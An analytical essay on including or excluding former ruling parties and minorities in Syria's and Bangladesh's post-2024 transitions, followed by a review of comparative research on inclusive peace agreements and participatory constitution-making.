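The conference could only make recommendations. Its closing statement supported freedom of expression, women's rights and the rule of law, but did not mention democracy. Some attendees said the statement differed little from a draft they had seen days earlier, according to Dialogue Initiatives.

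### A constitution in eleven days

On 2 March Sharaa appointed seven legal experts, two of them women, to write a constitutional declaration for the transition. They gave him a text on 12 March, and he signed it the next day. Excerpts had begun to reach the press within hours of the committee's appointment, which suggested to Alahmad, in *The Constitutional Declaration in Syria*, that somebody had written most of the declaration beforehand. The leaks do not prove this, since the near-complete draft that later appeared had 43 articles and the final text has 53. Either way, eleven days left no room for public debate.

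The declaration is meant to last five years. It says that Syria has a separation of powers, but its individual articles place few checks on the president's power.

| Subject | What the declaration provides |
|---|---|
| Parliament (Article 24) | The president appoints a third of the members and forms the committee that oversees the choice of the rest |
| Ministers (Articles 31 and 35) | The president appoints and dismisses them, and parliament cannot remove them |
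| Emergency powers (Article 41) | The president needs approval from a security council he chairs; parliament votes only on an extension after three months |
| Constitutional Court (Article 47) | The president appoints all seven judges |
| Amendments (Article 50) | Only the president can propose them, and two-thirds of parliament must approve |

Despite the two-thirds rule for amendments, President Sharaa could change the declaration with the support of only half the members he does not appoint. He appoints 70 members, which implies a full legislature of 210, so an amendment needs 140 votes. If all his appointees vote for it, he needs 70 of the other 140 members.

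The declaration justifies these powers as necessary for the transition. This argument has some force in a country with dozens of armed factions and no working parliament. Human Rights Watch (2025) accepted that a transition can warrant temporary extraordinary measures, but warned that these powers risked entrenching authoritarian rule. A rare poll that March found broad public support for the new government's approach, although communities differed over inclusion and the future legal system.

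Kurdish politicians rejected the text at once. Reuters' *Kurdish-led Syrian group rejects Islamist authorities' new constitution framework* (2025) reported that the Kurdish-led group governing the northeast wanted it rewritten. The Kurdish National Council, an umbrella group of parties opposed to that administration, also called it disappointing. The government could dismiss only the first complaint as coming from an armed rival. Hikmat al-Hijri, one of three senior Druze sheikhs, said the declaration was exclusionary and did not reflect Syria's diversity. Alawites, Assad's religious minority, had no comparable organisation at first, but by November 2025 a new Alawite council was calling for federalism and its supporters were demonstrating on the coast.

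Daghim had reported "a great rejection" of quotas and federalism at the committee's provincial meetings. Most Syrians may well agree. But the groups that wanted federalism or decentralisation were minorities, so a nationwide count of opinions would always have gone against them.

### The coast and Suwayda

While the seven experts were at work, violence killed about 1,400 people on the coast and in west-central Syria. Fighters loyal to Assad attacked government forces on 6 March, after an arrest operation. Government troops, allied fighters and armed civilians then massacred Alawites over several days. *Violations against civilians in the coastal and western-central regions*, a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, found that members of government forces had probably committed war crimes, but found no evidence of a government policy or plan for the attacks. An inquiry appointed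 by Sharaa identified 298 suspects in the military factions and 265 linked to the former government.

The attack of 6 March supports the government's security argument, because it showed that Assad's former soldiers could still do great damage. It is weaker evidence on whether a seat at the conference would have helped. The attackers were fighting to reverse their defeat, and an invitation to a conference without binding powers would hardly have satisfied them. Most of the dead were civilians, who had no one to speak for them because Assad's officials had been excluded.

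The link between political exclusion and violence is stronger in Suwayda. The province had partly governed itself during the war, and its leaders disagreed about how far to trust Damascus. *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law violations*, by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, lists several causes of the tension. These include fear of political marginalisation, disputes between Druze and Bedouin over land and water, drug smuggling, the spread of weapons and covert Israeli support for Druze militias.

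The immediate trigger was the kidnapping of a Druze merchant on 11 July 2025. Druze and Bedouin fighters took hostages from each other, and the government sent in troops to restore order. Troops and tribal fighters killed Druze civilians. After Israeli air strikes, government forces withdrew and Druze groups attacked Bedouin civilians. Thousands of tribal fighters then arrived from other provinces and burned nearly every home in 35 villages. More than 1,700 people died and nearly 200,000 fled, according to UN News' *Syria* (2026).

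Before July, Hijri was one of several competing Druze leaders, and some of the others were negotiating with Damascus. The commission found that the killings cemented his position. A better constitutional process might have given his rivals visible gains from cooperating, although it would not have settled a feud over grazing land. In March 2026 much of the province was still outside government control. The New Region reported that the government responded to the findings by promising to hold everyone responsible to account.

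### How the Kurds came in

Syria's first assembly after Assad was not directly elected. The government argued that a general election was impossible while millions were displaced and many had no papers. In June 2025 Sharaa created a committee to supervise local electoral bodies, and in October about 6,000 electors voted for members. The authorities postponed the vote in Suwayda and in areas under SDF control. Sharaa did not announce his 70 appointees until July 2026. Al-Monitor described SDF Kurds as sidelined in the headline of its report, *Syria announces Sharaa's parliamentary appointees, SDF Kurds sidelined* (2026).

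By then the SDF had lost most of its bargaining power. On 10 March 2025 its commander, Mazloum Abdi, had agreed with Sharaa to integrate the northeast's civil and military institutions into the state. The deal gave the SDF no part in the declaration that Sharaa signed three days later, and the two sides spent the rest of the year arguing over how to carry it out. In January 2026 government forces captured most of the SDF's territory. An agreement on 30 January let its remaining fighters join the army in brigades of their own. Earlier that month Sharaa had recognised Kurdish as a national language by decree.

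Aldroubi (2026) reports in *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* that in August experts called the SDF's integration a milestone, but Kurdish rights were still not in the constitution. This matters because a president who grants rights by decree can also withdraw them that way.

Some of the excluded leaders have since received positions. Abdi is now a presidential adviser, and on 26 November 2026 the assembly announced that Sharaa had appointed Ilham Ahmad, the Kurdish administration's former chief diplomat, as a member. Her appointment brought the total to 206, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian President Appoints Ilham Ahmad to People's Assembly* (2026). In early December Abdi said that Kurds had decided to help build the new state and were working to get their rights into the constitution, according to ANHA's *Abdi* (2026).

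The SDF joined the army and its leaders then got places, so the government can claim that its entry condition worked. But the government needed a military campaign to enforce it, and the SDF's leaders now owe their places to the president. They might have had a stronger claim to speak for the northeast in February 2025, when they still controlled it.

The permanent constitution would be the next chance to include them. ANHA's *Syria’s permanent constitution* (2026) reports that, as of 22 November 2026, the government had announced neither a drafting committee nor a timetable. ANHA is a Kurdish news agency with its own sympathies, but this claim is easy to check. Because the drafters are still unknown, it is too early to say that the exclusions of 2025 will last.

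### Thirty parties in Dhaka

Bangladesh's interim government consulted far more widely than Syria's. Its head, Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel laureate who belonged to no party, set up eleven reform commissions. In February 2025 he added a National Consensus Commission to find out which of their proposals the parties would accept. Months of dialogue with about 30 parties produced the July National Charter, according to The Daily Star's *Citizens have already answered the ‘amendment or reform’ question* (2026).

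The commission chose parties largely according to their side in the uprising. It invited parties that had opposed Hasina, including the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami and the National Citizen Party, which student leaders had recently founded. It left out Hasina's Awami League and the Jatiya Party, which had served as a compliant opposition in her parliaments. Invitations did not depend on past votes, since the National Citizen Party had never fought an election and the Awami League had won at least 30% of the vote in each of the four competitive elections between 1991 and 2008.

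On 10 May 2025, after days of protests demanding a ban, the government prohibited all Awami League activity until a tribunal had finished trying the party and its leaders. The Election Commission then suspended the party's registration, which kept it out of the next election. The ban confirmed an exclusion that had begun three months earlier, when the consensus talks opened without the party.

The government's first reason was accountability. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died during the uprising, most of them shot by security forces. In November 2025 the tribunal sentenced Hasina, who was in India, to death for crimes against humanity. The government also cited national security and the safety of protest leaders and trial witnesses.

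The same UN office had advised against party bans in February 2025 because they could disenfranchise a large part of the electorate. It is hard to attribute this advice to sympathy for Hasina, since the office's own report is among the strongest evidence against her government. A court can convict the people who ordered the shootings without denying representation to everyone who once voted for them. The ban's defenders could reply that the leaders had shown no remorse and still controlled the party from abroad.

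### A charter without an agreed next step

About two dozen parties signed the July Charter on 17 October 2025. It would limit a prime minister to ten years in office, protect the independence of the courts and create an upper house with 100 members. The National Citizen Party did not sign that day because it wanted a legal guarantee that the promises would be kept. Four left-wing parties also refused, partly over the Charter's treatment of the constitution's founding principles. These parties had a say in the text because they took part in the talks, whereas the Awami League was not given the chance to take part.

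The BNP signed the Charter but recorded its dissent on several points, including the upper house. The Charter would allocate that chamber's 100 seats by each party's share of the national vote, while the BNP preferred to allocate them by share of lower-house seats. A party that won 48% of the vote and 70% of the constituencies would get 48 upper-house seats under the Charter's rule, so it would need allies to pass a constitutional amendment there. The BNP's rule would give it 70 seats, enough to pass the amendment through that chamber alone.

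Nearly 69% of voters approved the reforms on 12 February 2026. The BNP won a large majority in the parliamentary election held the same day. The new members were also meant to sit as a Constitutional Reform Council, but the BNP's members declined to take the council's oath, according to IANS's *Bangladesh* (2026). The BNP wants parliament to amend the constitution in the ordinary way, under Article 142. The opposition alliance led by Jamaat insists on the council because voters approved it. *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh’s Constitution* (Hossain, 2026) describes the two sides as sharing a goal but disagreeing about how to reach it.

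The route affects the content because a parliamentary committee is free to depart from the Charter. The committee's chairman has said that it will also consider proposals found only in the BNP's manifesto. BSS's *All signed proposals of July Charter will be implemented* (2026) reported that in September the government's chief whip promised to implement every proposal "signed in the July Charter". That promise may not cover the whole text when it comes from a party that signed with reservations.

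Parliament formed the twelve-member committee on 13 July 2026, and opposition members walked out. They have boycotted the committee since, although it says they can still join. By 3 December the committee had met eleven times and hoped to finish its report that month, according to *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026). Nearly ten months after the referendum, the main constitutional reforms were still proposals. If the BNP amends the constitution alone, the new rules will come from only one of the parties that the consensus talks were supposed to bind together.

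Leaving out the Awami League probably made the Charter easier to agree on, but it did not create a lasting consensus among the other parties. They had been united against Hasina, and once she was gone they were competing for power.

### Whether a fallen ruler's supporters should have a seat

South Africa is a weak precedent for Syria or Bangladesh, although people who favour including old ruling parties often cite it. The National Party kept its seat in negotiations after decades of apartheid, but de Klerk still controlled the army and the state, so there could be no settlement without him. Assad and Hasina had already lost control of both. If seats go to those who can disrupt a settlement, their successors had little need to invite them.

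Yemen offers a better argument for exclusion. Saleh's party kept a large share of power after he resigned, but this did not reconcile him to losing power himself, and he helped the Houthis seize the capital. Iraq's de-Baathification is evidence against exclusion, because it gave many former party members a reason to oppose the new order.

An old ruling party's claim to a seat depends largely on whether it represented anybody. The Baath Party had governed Syria for six decades without a free election, and many people joined it to get a job. Excluding it silenced few real supporters, though it left open who would speak for Alawites. Millions of Bangladeshis had freely voted for the Awami League, at least until 2008, and they had no other party to turn to. Its claim to a seat is therefore much stronger. Barring only members charged with crimes would have met most of the demand for accountability,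 but not the protesters' demand that the party disappear.

An earlier such ban in Bangladesh lasted less than a month. Hasina's government outlawed Jamaat on 1 August 2024, under the same anti-terrorism law that the interim government later amended to ban her party. Her government fell on 5 August, and the interim government then lifted the ban on Jamaat, which now leads the opposition in parliament.

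## Peace agreements: what the comparative studies found

The cases described so far do not show a single pattern. South Africa's settlement survived the Conservative Party's boycott, while the Houthis took 35 seats in Yemen's dialogue and still went to war. Political scientists have looked for a general pattern by comparing many peace agreements and recording how soon fighting resumed after each. Most use data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, which counts a conflict between a government and an armed group as active in any year with at least 25 battle deaths, so a year with fewer counts as peace.

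### Whether every armed group must sign

Fen Osler Hampson argued in 1996 that it was "absolutely essential that all the warring parties have a seat at the negotiation table", because a group left out would have more reason to return to violence. Roy Licklider wanted mediators to bring in all the important players and warned them against an easy deal with moderates. Jeffrey Rubin accepted that more parties make an agreement harder to reach, but he expected a deal to have a better chance of surviving if it included everyone able to disrupt it. Unlike Hampson's argument, the other two would allow a convener to leave out a warring party too weak to matter.

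Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, discusses all three and splits their argument into two claims, that groups outside an agreement will keep fighting and that this fighting will drive the signatories back to war. Earlier writers had implied the second claim more than stated it. Nilsson accepted the first but doubted the second. In her account, two sides settle once fighting and talking have taught them enough about each other's strength and resolve to roughly agree on how further war would turn out. Some rebel groups reach that point with the government sooner than others. A government and a rebel group that sign a partial agreement know who has not signed and usually expect those groups to fight on. They took this into account when they signed, so further attacks by those groups give them little new reason to break the deal.

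Her test covered 82 agreements in 40 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She used a Cox proportional hazards model to compare how soon peace fails after agreements that differ in one respect, such as whether they leave out a rebel group, while allowing for other differences, such as how deadly the war was. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a peace still holding today is twice as likely to fail in the next short period as it would be without that difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half as likely. The effect on the chance of lasting peace depends on the starting risk. If the yearly risk doubles from 10% to 20%, the chance of five years of peace falls from 59% to 33%, but if it doubles from 1% to 2%, the chance falls only from 95% to 90%.

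Nilsson measured peace both by whether anyone in the conflict was still fighting and by whether the signatories were fighting each other, because the two measures can give different results. In 1991 the Colombian government signed an agreement with the EPL, a rebel group, while two other groups, FARC and the ELN, did not sign and fought on. The agreement failed at once by the first measure, but by the second it lasted for 13 years, until clashes between the government and the EPL again reached 25 deaths in 2004.

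| Comparison | Whose fighting counts | Hazard ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements that left a group out, against all-inclusive ones | Anyone in the conflict | 1.84 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| The same agreements | Signatories only | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Groups that had not signed, against groups that had | The group and the government | 2.00 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Signatories to a partial agreement, against other signatories | The group and the government | 1.14 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
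| Signatories while an outside group was fighting, against other signatories | The group and the government | 1.05 | 0.4 to 2.7 |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from her published test statistics. Where a range includes 1, chance could easily explain the difference.

Leaving a group out raised the risk of renewed violence in the conflict as a whole by 84%, and a group that had not signed was twice as likely to fight as one that had. These results support Hampson's claim about outsiders. But Nilsson found that exclusion had no significant effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with each other, even while an outside group was fighting. In the Philippines, for example, the government and the Moro National Liberation Front kept their 1996 agreement although two other groups fought on. Three signatories of Burundi's 2000 agreement also stayed at peace while two groups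 outside it continued the war.

The evidence for her second result is weaker than for her first because it depends on only about 30 breakdowns of peace between signatories. Her data are consistent with anything from a halving to more than a doubling of the risk that signatories return to war when a group outside the agreement is fighting. Like the Philippine and Burundian examples, the data show that a partial peace is possible, but they do not establish that outsiders have no effect on it.

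She also estimated that, in a typical case, peace would last about eight years for a group that had signed and two for one that had not. For partial agreements alone, the estimates were six years for groups that had signed and one and a half for those that had not. She treats these figures as indicative only, because she had to use a simpler model to produce them.

Her main results held when she removed outlying cases, allowed for national income and type of government, or adjusted for Chad, which had signed nine agreements. But the 84% increase was no longer statistically significant when she used a simple count of the warring parties instead of separating two-party conflicts from the rest. The doubled risk for non-signatories also lost significance when she allowed for whether the agreement shared power. She thinks signing works partly through power-sharing, since groups outside an agreement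 rarely get anything from it. This is reasonable, but it means that a group may keep the peace because of what it received and not because it took part.

Her category of excluded groups contains every group that had not signed, including those that boycotted the talks and those that negotiated and then refused the terms. A convener therefore cannot infer from the doubled risk what inviting these groups would have achieved, because some of them had turned down an invitation.

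Another difficulty is that some groups may be more willing both to sign and to stop fighting, which Nilsson accepts would be a problem. Her earlier dissertation, *In the Shadow of Settlement* (2006), suggests that weakness may be one reason. It found that peace was more fragile when the rebel group that signed was strong relative to the government. If weak groups are also more willing to sign, some of the difference between signatories and outsiders is due to weakness rather than to signing. The dissertation also found no benefit from more inclusive deals, but it is not an independent replication because Nilsson used the same kind of data in both studies.

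### Civil society

In *Anchoring the Peace*, Nilsson (2012) ran the first statistical test of whether peace lasts longer when an agreement involves civil society, meaning voluntary organisations such as churches, trade unions, and women's and human rights groups. She expected their involvement to give the agreement more legitimacy. It could also show the armed parties that the public had little desire for more war.

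The study covered 83 agreements, 28 of which involved civil society. According to a summary published by Conciliation Resources, the risk of renewed fighting between the signatories was 64% lower for those 28, after allowing for factors such as economic development and the length and intensity of the war. The effect on peace in the conflict as a whole was especially strong in undemocratic countries.

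This is weaker evidence for giving civil society seats than it first appears. Nilsson classified agreements from their texts, and she counted an agreement if civil society had helped to draft it or if it only promised civil society a role afterwards. Some of the 28 may therefore have given these groups no seat. Political parties were also involved in 22 of the 28, and she found that peace was more likely to hold when both took part. Only six agreements involved civil society without parties, which is too few to separate the effect of civil society from that of parties with much confidence.

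Later work has not clearly confirmed the result. *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace* (Krause, Krause and Bränfors, 2018) included civil society as a control variable. It made no significant difference in the main analysis, and it was associated with a shorter peace when all the controls were used together. The two studies measured different outcomes. The 64% figure concerns fighting between signatories, while Krause and colleagues counted fighting by any armed group in the same conflict. Still, a strong and general effect should have been visible in both.

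### The Geneva project

Paffenholz compared 40 negotiations, including some that ended without an agreement. More than 30 researchers studied the cases in detail between 2011 and 2015 as part of a project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Paffenholz lists seven types of inclusion: seats at the table, observer status, consultations, high-level workshops where participants try to solve problems, inclusive commissions such as those that monitor an agreement or review a constitution, referendums, and mass action. The successful cases always combined several of these types.

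The project's main finding was that the additional participants' influence mattered more than their number. Parties reached and implemented agreements much more often when these participants could shape how the agreement dealt with the causes of the conflict, or how the parties carried it out. The benefit was greater still when women's groups had influence. Paffenholz reports only one case in which many influential participants took part and the talks produced no agreement, although mediators often fear that broader participation will prevent one.

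A group's influence is hard to judge separately from whether the talks succeeded. Researchers can look for the group's demands in the text of an agreement, but talks that collapse leave no text to check. Researchers who know how a process ended may therefore see more influence in the successful cases, even if the groups in the failed ones argued just as well.

The project is more persuasive on why seats often fail to bring influence. Women had a quota in Yemen's National Dialogue, but they rarely voted together, so many of their proposals failed. In Burundi, Hutu negotiators objected to the women's groups because they thought many of the groups represented only Tutsis. Kenyan women did better in 2008 after Graça Machel, a member of the African Union's mediation team, pressed them to overcome their differences.

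Esra Cuhadar, who had worked on the project's case studies, later examined the types of civil society inclusion separately with Druckman in *Let the people speak!* (2024). They added each type in turn to an existing statistical model of 50 peace agreements, in which the fairness of the negotiating process was a key predictor of durable peace. Only inclusive commissions improved the prediction, possibly because they keep civil society involved after the signing, when parties often stop carrying out what they agreed. The test may understate the effect of the other types, because if a seat for civil society works by making the talks fairer, that benefit is already included in the original model's measure of fairness. Even so, the results do not directly support the idea that peace lasts longer when civil society is at the table.

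### Women signatories

Politicians and campaigners often say that women's participation makes a peace agreement 35% more likely to last 15 years, and the Canadian government used the figure in its foreign aid policy. *Tangible Evidence or Wishful Thinking?*, a blog post from the Canadian policy research centre CIPS, traced the figure through a UN Women publication to a one-page annex in a 2015 report, which did not explain the method. Laurel Stone wrote the annex, and the closest thing to a full analysis was her working paper in *Women Transforming Conflict* (Stone 2014). It covered 156 agreements and concluded that local women's participation could help peace in the short term. CIPS found that even this short-term link lost statistical significance in every model that controlled for other factors, such as democracy and peacekeeping.

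Krause and colleagues ran a better test, counting only women who signed an agreement for a government, a rebel group or civil society, because a signatory had probably had a real say in the talks. They left out women who signed for international organisations. Across 82 agreements between 1989 and 2011, peace was about 90% less likely to fail at any given time if a woman had signed. In a simpler comparison, the chance that fighting had not resumed after 20 years was about 70% with a woman's signature and 25% without one.

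These differences are very large, but they come from only six peace processes: El Salvador, Guatemala, Northern Ireland, Papua New Guinea, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. One more collapse would lower the share of agreements that held by 17 percentage points. Much else can also differ between agreements. Northern Ireland's had women signatories, but it also had the support of parties close to the loyalist paramilitaries and was approved in two referendums.

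Krause and colleagues suggest that women who signed agreements linked the talks to women's organisations outside. Those organisations supplied proposals and later pressed the parties to keep their promises. In Guatemala, Luz Méndez of the rebel delegation held regular discussions with women's groups, and the agreements promised women equal access to land and credit. After El Salvador's agreement, women's groups alerted female negotiators to discrimination in the programmes for former fighters, and women eventually made up a third of those who received land.

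The team also found that, ten years after signing, the parties had carried out a median of 89% of the provisions in the five comprehensive agreements with women signatories, against 77% in the 29 without. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the case studies cover only processes in which women signed. A stronger test would include countries where women's organisations were just as active but no woman signed. One of the six cases, Papua New Guinea, also fits the explanation poorly, because the only woman delegate, Ruby Miringka, had strong ties to women's groups but little effect on the content of the agreement.

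Holdmann, Avilés Irahola and Löhr (2024), in *Women negotiating peace*, extended the study by seven years.

| | Krause and colleagues | Holdmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1989 to 2011 | 1989 to 2018 |
| Agreements | 82 | 95 |
| Agreements counted as signed by women | 6 | 9 |
| Hazard ratio in the first model | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The effect was smaller but still statistically significant. Among the new cases, fighting resumed 15 months after Colombia's 2016 agreement with FARC and 22 months after the 2014 agreement between the Philippine government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front.

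Five of the nine agreements with women signatories held, compared with 25 of the other 86. (The paper gives the failure rate for the second group as 81%, but 61 failures out of 86 is 71%.) In a standard test using only these counts, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The model gives stronger evidence because it also takes into account when agreements failed. Of the 61 failed agreements without a woman's signature, 43 failed within a year, while none of the four with women signatories failed that early.

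This supports the earlier finding but does not independently replicate it, because Holdmann and colleagues reused the earlier team's coding for the years up to 2011. Barnes points out in *Women in Peace Negotiations and the Effects on Agreement Durability* that the small number of cases has probably discouraged other tests.

Researchers disagree more about provisions for women in the text of an agreement. Holdmann and colleagues found that these had no significant effect on how long peace lasted. Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues studied 286 agreements in *Involving Women in Peace Deals Reduces Chance of a Conflict Restarting* (2025) and found that measures to include women in post-war society reduced the probability of renewed conflict by 11%, or by 37% when the UN also led the process. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement, since Holdmann and colleagues gave a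 single mention of women or girls the same weight as a detailed programme. Despite the newer article's title, its percentages concern what an agreement promises women, so they are not evidence about the effect of giving women seats at the negotiating table.

Most of this research treats women's participation as a means to another end, such as a longer peace. *Power over Presence* objects that researchers know far less about what participation does for local women. Women might have a strong claim to a seat even if their presence did not prolong peace, since they too will have to live under the agreement.

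### Protest and the problem of cause

Unarmed groups seldom get a seat just because they would be useful. *Pushing the doors open* (Nilsson and Svensson, 2023) examined how they get one, using monthly data on peacemaking in every civil conflict in Africa and the Americas from 1989 to 2018. It counted only substantial roles, as a mediator or a full participant. Civil society protests made it more likely that people from outside the warring parties would have a seat, but efforts to build trust through dialogue had no such effect.

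This suggests that power influences who gets a seat even among unarmed people. It also complicates the research on durability, because a movement strong enough to win a seat might have helped to keep the peace without one. During Liberia's talks in 2003, women activists barricaded the negotiators in when progress stalled, and they later went to the disarmament camps to persuade fighters to give up their guns. Liberia counts as a case with women signatories, but it is hard to separate the effect of their signatures on the peace from the effect of the movement.

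Page Fortna's research, which Krause and colleagues cite, found that peacekeepers tend to go to the most difficult places and that peace lasts longer when they do. In Nilsson's 2008 results, a government and a rebel group were twice as likely to fight again where non-UN peacekeepers were present. Holdmann and colleagues found a slightly higher risk of renewed conflict with every extra 100 UN soldiers or police. Because peacekeepers tend to be sent to harder cases, these correlations don't show that they cause renewed fighting.

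Estimates of the effect of inclusion may be biased in the opposite direction, because easier conflicts may allow more of it. In a hypothetical set of 80 conflicts, half are easy to settle and half are hard. Peace holds in 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, regardless of who takes part. The parties agree to broad talks in 30 of the easy conflicts and 10 of the hard ones. Peace therefore holds after 27 of the 40 broad negotiations and 17 of the 40 narrow ones. Broad talks appear to raise the success rate from 43% to 68%, although they have no effect in this example.

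Researchers try to deal with selection bias by comparing conflicts that are similar in length, intensity and other respects, but they cannot measure everything that makes a war easy to end, such as how much the leaders want peace. Krause and colleagues reply that any single hidden cause is less likely because the women in their six cases reached the table by different routes, some through rebel groups, some through governments and others through civil society. They concede that they had too few cases to test for selection bias with advanced methods and cannot fully exclude it.

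A separate problem is that a study of peace agreements leaves out every negotiation that never produced one. Another made-up example has 100 attempts to negotiate with every armed group and 100 with only some of them.

| | All groups invited | Some groups invited |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Agreements reached | 30 | 60 |
| Agreements that last | 24 | 36 |
| Share of agreements that last | 80% | 60% |
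| Share of attempts that bring lasting peace | 24% | 36% |

A study of signed agreements alone could favour inviting everyone even if doing so made lasting peace less likely overall, because it would leave out talks that failed. The actual success rates are unknown. Nilsson noted in 2008 that deciding whether a partial agreement is better than none would require studying conflicts without a settlement too. *Rebel commitment to peace processes* (2026) distinguishes rebel groups that leave during informal contacts, during formal talks and after signing. Only those that leave after signing would appear in a list of signatories.

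The Geneva project partly avoids this problem because it includes talks that failed, but it has only 40 cases. Nilsson and Svensson's monthly data are promising because they record peace efforts as well as agreements, though their study explains who gets a seat, not whether peace lasts. Nilsson's (2026) review chapter in *Impact of civil society on peace agreements* still lists the causes of inclusion among subjects that need more research.

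### Whether the content matters more

Some recent work argues that researchers and mediators have paid too much attention to who takes part and too little to what the fighting is about. For *What Are They Fighting For?*, Brosché, Raattamaa and Lonergan (2025) listed rebel groups' public demands and then read 253 agreements from 1990 to 2013, about 3,500 pages, to see which demands each one addressed. A provision counted only if it matched a demand, so a promise of elections did not count if the group had never asked for them. *A substantive approach to peace* (2025), a journal article on the same question, also notes that earlier research concentrated on the process of negotiation.

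The average agreement addressed 43% of a group's demands. Brosché and colleagues estimate that such an agreement had an 85% chance of being followed by a year of peace, compared with 63% for one that addressed none. The relationship between demands addressed and peace was statistically significant after one and three years, and weaker after five. Agreements addressed 69% of the demands for a referendum (34 of 49), but only 18% of the demands for a national dialogue, which would have widened participation.

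In the main analysis, the relationship was significant only after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as the strength of the rebels and the number of deaths. They also counted each agreement in a peace process separately and measured the share of the rebels' demands addressed up to that point. Nepal therefore appears four times in 2006, with the share of the Maoists' demands addressed rising from 26% in May to 83% in November. When the researchers combined agreements from the same year, they found an effect of similar size.

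More importantly, the study did not control for who had taken part, so it cannot show that content matters more than participation. The two are also hard to separate, because participants write the terms. Krause and colleagues think women signatories prolonged peace partly by improving those terms. If so, comparing only agreements with the same content would hide some of the benefit of inclusion. The new measure also covers only the demands of armed groups, so it cannot show whether peace lasts longer when an agreement meets the demands of people who never fought.

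Sudan illustrates both arguments. Nilsson and Svensson cite it as a case where protest won civil society a seat at the table, since a mass movement helped topple Omar al-Bashir in 2019 and civil society then took part in the 2020 peace talks. Brosché and colleagues treat it as a warning, since full-scale civil war broke out soon after military leaders and pro-democracy groups signed another agreement in December 2022. A former aide to Sudan's prime minister complained that the talks had been about "distribution and who sits at the table", with no real mediation on the issues.

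The researchers disagree about which agreements succeeded. Brosché and colleagues present Colombia's 2016 agreement with FARC as a success because it dealt with the issues behind the war. Holdmann and colleagues count it as a failure after 15 months because their measure includes fighting by groups that never signed. As with the EPL agreement of 1991, the answer depends on whether an agreement has to end the whole conflict or only the fighting between its signatories.

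## New constitutions: what the comparative studies found

A peace agreement fails if fighting resumes, but a constitution can fail in more than one way. Most comparative studies of constitution-making examine whether a country became more democratic in the years after it adopted a new constitution, while others measure how long the constitution stayed in force. A constitution can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Mexico's constitution dates from 1917, but one party ruled under it for about seventy years. South Africa's interim constitution lasted less than three years, but the country held its first democratic election under it.

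This research is fairly new. According to Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), scholars in the first half of the twentieth century mostly described the institutions that constitutions created and paid little attention to how the constitutions were made.

Different measures of democracy also give different results. In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) examined the 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. On the Polity scale, which runs from -10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), democracy rose after 73 of them and fell or stayed the same after 45. On a second index, which combines several others, it rose after 51 and fell after 72.

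### Participation at three stages

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi split constitution-making into three stages and scored how much influence the public had at each. The first stage, drafting, includes choosing who writes the text, so this is when a convener gives out seats. In a later book, *Constituents before Assembly* (2017), they extended the data to 2014 and renamed the first stage "convening".

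| Stage | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The executive, its appointees or a ruling party controls the drafting | A legislature or elected body drafts under strong elite influence | Voters freely elect special drafters, or civil society has systematic input, or the process is very transparent |
| Debate | The same people decide in private | A partly open debate overrules no elite preference | A public debate visibly changes the draft |
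| Ratification | No referendum, or the executive decrees the text | An elected body approves, or voters do in a flawed referendum | Voters approve in a generally free and fair referendum |

In Peru in 1993, for example, a committee of the elected congress received comments from the public and reported on its work by radio, but seems to have ignored worries about the president's powers. The debate there scored 1. Some of the coding is doubtful. The 2015 article lists Morocco (2011) and Burma (2008) among countries that held no referendum on their constitutions, but both held one.

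The three scores add up to a total between 0 and 6. The team used a regression to test whether the total mattered, controlling for the country's earlier level of democracy, income, ethnic diversity, foreign aid and other differences. Each extra point was associated with a Polity score about 1.2 points higher in the first three years after adoption, and 1.7 points higher in years four to six. The team then entered the three stages into the regression separately.

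| Stage | Effect on Polity score, years 1 to 3 | Approximate 95% range | Effect, years 4 to 6 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2.24 | 0.2 to 4.3 | 3.24 | 1.1 to 5.3 |
| Debate | 1.11 | -1.7 to 3.9 | 0.37 | -2.2 to 3.0 |
| Ratification | -0.31 | -2.4 to 1.8 | 1.13 | -0.8 to 3.1 |

The ranges follow from the published standard errors. Only drafting had an effect in these years that chance would not easily explain. Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that drafting matters much more than the other two stages, but their figures do not establish this, because the ranges overlap so much that open debate could matter just as much. Only 17 constitutions had open drafting, and the regressions cover at most 78 constitutions because data were missing for the rest. On the second index, ratification also had a significant effect in years eight to ten.

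A simpler comparison shows the same pattern. Democracy improved after 82% of the constitutions with open drafting, but after only 45% of those where the public joined later.

They argue this is because rulers reveal their intentions at the start. If rulers let others help choose the drafters, groups out of power have a reason to invest in the process and can watch it from the inside. A referendum held after rulers have written the text only lets voters accept or reject what insiders have settled. Habib Khedher, who helped lead the drafting of Tunisia's 2014 constitution, told the team that the drafters had opened the process early because they mainly wanted to avoid a return to authoritarian rule.

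His account also suggests that politicians who already want democracy may both open the drafting and govern more democratically afterwards. Open drafting would then be a sign of their intentions rather than the cause of the later democracy. The article concedes that countries with early participation "tend to involve more serious democrats".

### Groups or individuals

The 2015 coding gave the same top score to a freely elected assembly and to wide public consultation, although only the assembly gives people seats. In *Being There Is Half the Battle*, Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019) studied 195 constitutions from about forty years and separated the participation of individual citizens from the inclusion of organised groups. When they considered both together, the inclusion of groups predicted gains in democracy and mass participation did not. In their view, an organised advocate inside the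 process helps a demand more than many supporters outside it.

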